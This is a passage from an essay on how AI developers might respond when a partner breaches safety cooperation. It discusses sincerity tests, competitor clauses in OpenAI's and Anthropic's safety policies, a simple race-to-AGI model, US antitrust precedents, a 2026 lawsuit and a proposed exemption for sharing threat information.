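One test is whether A would accept a response to its own breach that hurt it as much as this one hurts B. This is fairer than asking whether A would accept the same response, because a large developer may accept a rule that lets either side suspend cross-testing if it would barely notice losing B's tests. The best time to ask is before any dispute, when neither company knows which of them will need the rule.

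Another test, drawn from American employment law, is whether A has treated comparable misconduct the same way. In *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), a company refused to rehire a Black mechanic and gave his part in an unlawful protest as its reason. The Supreme Court said it would be especially relevant whether the company had kept or rehired white employees who had done something comparably serious. Similarly, if a partner that sells nothing in A's market hid an incident last year and A only sent it a stern letter, A needs to explain why B deserves worse.

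The most revealing test is whether A resumes cooperation when B complies. Suppose half the developers that withhold cooperation are sincere about their reasons. After an adequate report, 90 per cent of the sincere ones resume within a week, and so do 30 per cent of the others, to keep up appearances. Then 75 per cent of those that resume are sincere, but only 12.5 per cent of those that don't. These invented figures illustrate why a refusal to resume can be much stronger evidence of insincerity than a prompt resumption is of sincerity. This evidence is available only after the suspension has had its effect.

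A may also have both motives, as when its safety team wants the report and its sales team welcomes the delay. One test is whether A would have withheld the paper from a partner that did not compete with it. If so, the commercial gain is a side effect, though A still has a reason to keep the suspension short.

### The developer that pays for safety alone

A could reply that rivalry is a legitimate reason to withhold, because safety takes resources and B isn't contributing its share. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI made new monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing required. A developer that adds it can therefore do about 17 per cent less training than a rival that has the same supply of computing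 and skips the monitoring, since 1/1.2 is about 0.83.

OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) that its September pause had hurt its competitive position and that it could not tell whether its rivals followed comparable standards. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) quotes Anthropic's similar worry that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society a better way to decide what happens next. Anthropic also warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

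This is a serious argument about pausing, but it supports only a little withholding. A pays for its own monitoring whether or not it sends B a paper, so withholding it does not recover the cost. At most, the argument strengthens the earlier case for withholding research that would speed up a reckless partner. A should also distrust its own confidence because, as Felstead points out, each developer may believe it is the careful one and conclude that it should keep going.

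### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Two leading companies have written a version of the lone developer's argument into their safety policies. Under these policies, the protection on the company's own models changes.

OpenAI's clause is in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards that its dangerous models need. Under the revision that it announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI set four conditions:

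1. It would first rigorously confirm that the risks had actually changed.
2. It would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
3. It would assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It would still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

The clause drew immediate criticism. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quote Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, took the clause as a sign that nothing the company says about safety is "carved in stone". Others praised OpenAI for publishing the framework voluntarily.

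The critics are right that the fourth condition offers little protection by itself. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 per cent of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 80 per cent. OpenAI could lower its own figure to 81 per cent and still be more protective. If an attacker tries both models and the chances are independent, the attacker's chance of success rises from

1 − 0.99 × 0.80 = 20.8 per cent

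to

1 − 0.81 × 0.80 = 35.2 per cent.

The third condition should prevent this. But if the rival's model blocked no attacks, an attacker would succeed with it anyway, and OpenAI's adjustment would not improve that attacker's chances. The clause is easiest to defend in such a case, as long as the rival's model is just as capable and its owner isn't about to fix it. However, OpenAI decides for itself whether the case has arisen. Public acknowledgement at least lets outsiders challenge that decision.

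The clause probably still stands, but it may not last. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI still used the framework's thresholds when it classed its model Astra as Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra* on 1 September. It gave GPT-6 Cyber the same rating in November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. No published replacement had been found by early December. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described changes that tightened its monitoring and containment. It made them in response to its own incident and Astra's abilities, not a rival's conduct.

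Anthropic revised its equivalent document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quotes Anthropic's promise to delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". OpenAI's clause requires a competitor to have released something dangerous, whereas Anthropic's promise lapses once a competitor catches up, even if that competitor has taken every precaution. Anthropic's condition therefore isn't reciprocity, because it doesn't require anyone to defect.

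The policy is defensible because a company with a lead can use some of it to work on safety, whereas a company without one that delays may hand the market to somebody less careful. But if every developer adopted the same rule, at most one could have a significant lead, so at most one would have to delay, and in a close race none would. Tegmark told Axios that all the laboratories "succumb to the incentives", and argued that they might have avoided the race by turning their voluntary promises into law.

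### Why relaxing safeguards is harder to justify

A has a better case for withholding a paper from B than for weakening the safeguards on its own models. Weakening safeguards puts little pressure on B but saves A time and money, which gives A a reason to continue even after B's conduct improves. It therefore looks much more like a pretext than a countermeasure. It also creates a second source of danger that A can't fully reverse by restoring the safeguards, because anyone its model has helped to build a weapon will still know how to do it.

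### The University of Chicago model

In 2026 Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Wioletta Dziuda of the University of Chicago and Mattias Polborn of Vanderbilt University published a working paper on how competition affects safety. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes their model, in which firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. The first firm to build AGI gains an enormous amount, but an unsafe system may cause a catastrophe that hurts every firm, including those that lost the race or never entered it.

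The main result is that more firms make the race more dangerous, because each one moves resources from safety to speed. Firms may even keep racing after the expected value of AGI becomes negative, because they would suffer from another firm's catastrophe anyway and may as well try to win.

A much simpler model of the same kind shows why numbers matter. Each of *n* firms spends a share *x* of its resources on speed and the rest on safety. Its chance of winning is its share of everything the firms spend on speed. The winner's system is safe with probability 1 − *x*, and a safe win is worth 1. If each of the other firms spends *y* on speed, a firm expects

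*x*(1 − *x*)/(*x* + (*n* − 1)*y*).

Setting the derivative with respect to *x* to zero, and then setting *x* = *y* because the firms are identical, gives

*x* = (*n* − 1)/(2*n* − 1).

| Number of firms | Share spent on speed, and chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 10 | 47% |

With more rivals, a firm loses less by speeding up, because its own extra speed adds less to the total that it competes against.

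Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also found that a firm can sometimes help everyone, itself included, by credibly committing to go more slowly, since its competitors should then slow down too. The simple model gives the same result within limits. With two firms, each spends 33 per cent on speed and expects 0.333. The table shows what happens if A commits to less and B chooses its best reply:

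| A's share on speed | B's best reply | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (no commitment) | 33% | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 30% | 32% | 0.336 | 0.351 |
| 20% | 29% | 0.327 | 0.420 |

A little restraint leaves Company A no worse off, but a lot of restraint sets it back and mostly benefits Company B. The lone developer's complaint therefore has some basis. However, the simple model leaves out the damage a catastrophe does to firms that lost the race, and including that damage would give both companies more reason for restraint.

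The result about commitment counts against competitor clauses, under which developer A's promise to go slow lapses when developer B catches up. B has reason to slow down only if it believes that A will stay slow, but such a clause lets B end A's restraint by going faster.

The Chicago paper is less useful to A in deciding whether to withhold cooperation. Its results are theoretical, with no measurements of real AI companies, and depend on the assumption that being first is enormously valuable. In the university's account, the firms decide how to divide their own resources and do not share safety research. Sharing might let B become safer without spending more, which would ease the model's central trade-off.

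A company could also misuse the result. If fewer firms mean a safer race, A might claim that driving B out of the market is a safety measure. Dziuda does suggest limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, but she is discussing public policy, whereas A would choose which competitor to remove and profit from the choice. Such choices face particular scrutiny under American antitrust law when competitors make them together.

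### Refusing alone and excluding together

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. A decision A makes alone is not an agreement, and in *United States v. Colgate & Co.* (1919) the Supreme Court recognised that a business without a monopolistic purpose may generally choose its trading partners. A can therefore usually stop sending B its research without breaking antitrust law, even if stopping breaches its contract.

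The main exception concerns companies that have, or are close to gaining, a monopoly. In *Aspen Skiing Co. v. Aspen Highlands Skiing Corp.* (1985), the owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains ended a joint ticket it had sold for years with the owner of the fourth, and refused to sell its rival lift tickets even at full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company, partly because it had given up sales without a good business reason. In 2004 the Court placed that decision at or near the outer limit of liability. A dominant developer that abruptly ended safety cooperation with a small rival might face a similar claim, but a documented breach by the rival would give it a legitimate reason for ending the cooperation.

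Withholding cooperation as a group is legally riskier than doing so alone. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress makers had agreed not to supply shops that also sold copies of their designs. The Supreme Court held that the boycott was unlawful, and would have been even if the copying was also illegal. So if developer A persuades four others to stop sharing with developer B after B defects, they can't rely only on B's wrongdoing to justify it.

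However, joint exclusion is not always automatically unlawful. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a purchasing cooperative had expelled an office supplies shop without a hearing. The Court held that this was not automatically unlawful unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something that competitors needed. Vulnerability reports from all the leading developers might come close to being something competitors need. If a company could not safely sell its model without them, cutting off its access would seriously harm its business and endanger its users.

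A should therefore decide on its own and not ask B's other partners to join in. An expulsion from a shared body such as the Frontier Model Forum would be easier to defend if an outside panel decided it under published rules than if the member's competitors voted on it. The Court did not require a hearing in the stationery case, but a hearing would still provide some evidence that the members acted because of the breach.

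### Writing the consequences into an agreement

Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, which means they won't consider a justification. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead thinks a formal agreement to pause AI development could be illegal per se, because it limits what the companies produce.

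He also points out that the terms that would make a pause work, including verification and consequences for defection, would prove to a court that the companies had an agreement. He thinks a version in which each company contracts separately with an auditor would be more defensible, but would still carry some risk.

This affects A and B less, since their agreement covers warnings, tests and research and does not stop either from selling anything. They should still write down what happens after a breach. A clause that suspends research drafts until an incident report arrives is much easier to defend than one that also requires the defector to delay its next model. The delay would give A a direct interest in accusing B and bring the agreement close to a restriction on output.

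Safety may not be enough to justify such a restriction. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead allows that a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. But he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years testing whether a court would accept that argument.

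Developers have less official guidance than they used to. In December 2024 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had described "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to harm competition. The agencies considered the guidelines outdated. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, dissented from the withdrawal. By June 2026 the agencies had opened a joint public inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and several respondents had asked them to protect safety work between AI companies.

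New guidelines would not remove every risk, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue. Felstead describes two other options. Companies can ask the Department of Justice for its view of a particular plan through a business review. They may also be covered by a federal law on joint research, which guarantees the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. The law excludes agreements that restrict output, so it might help with cross-testing but not with a joint pause.

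### The September 2026 lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in Northern California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow down AI development, and say this reduces the value of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to subscribers. They want to represent other paying subscribers across the country.

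Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement by senior staff at several laboratories about "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

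Public support for an essay seems weak evidence of a binding agreement. In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and held that similar conduct alone is not enough. But a court could infer an agreement from what the companies said to each other in private. The first reports appeared the day after the filing, before the companies had commented, so they contain only the plaintiffs' allegations.

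The plaintiffs object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company that slows down on its own. This distinction would help A as long as it withholds its paper without coordinating with anyone else. The lawsuit does not challenge exchanging warnings about attackers, and a victory for the plaintiffs would not by itself make that illegal.

### The proposed exemption for threat information

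Companies disagree about whether they need special permission to cooperate. Amodei wanted the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one, and OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, later took the same view of its work with Anthropic and Google. They may disagree partly because they have different kinds of cooperation in mind, since an agreed slowdown is legally much riskier than a joint safety test.

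Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. An unnamed source said in mid-September that the proposal had become part of an annual defence bill, according to a story carried by Claims Journal. The story gave any AI proposal slim odds of passing before the end of the year.

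The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 provides a precedent. It states that exchanging technical signs of a cyber threat, or ways to defend against one, for cybersecurity purposes does not violate antitrust law. Felstead thinks the Act might already cover some research that AI developers share, but recommends an explicit rule because this is uncertain.

As described, the Banks–Schiff proposal would allow companies to share information but not require it. A could still withhold its paper, and companies that jointly cut B off could not assume that an exemption for sharing would protect them. The exemption would matter most for urgent alerts. Currently, a company that doesn't want to help a rival can cite antitrust risk, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the fear is real. Felstead suggests that such a fear may explain why the 2025 cross-tests covered only public models, but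 the companies may also have wanted to protect their secrets. With a clear exemption, A could no longer cite antitrust law as its reason for not warning B about an attack.
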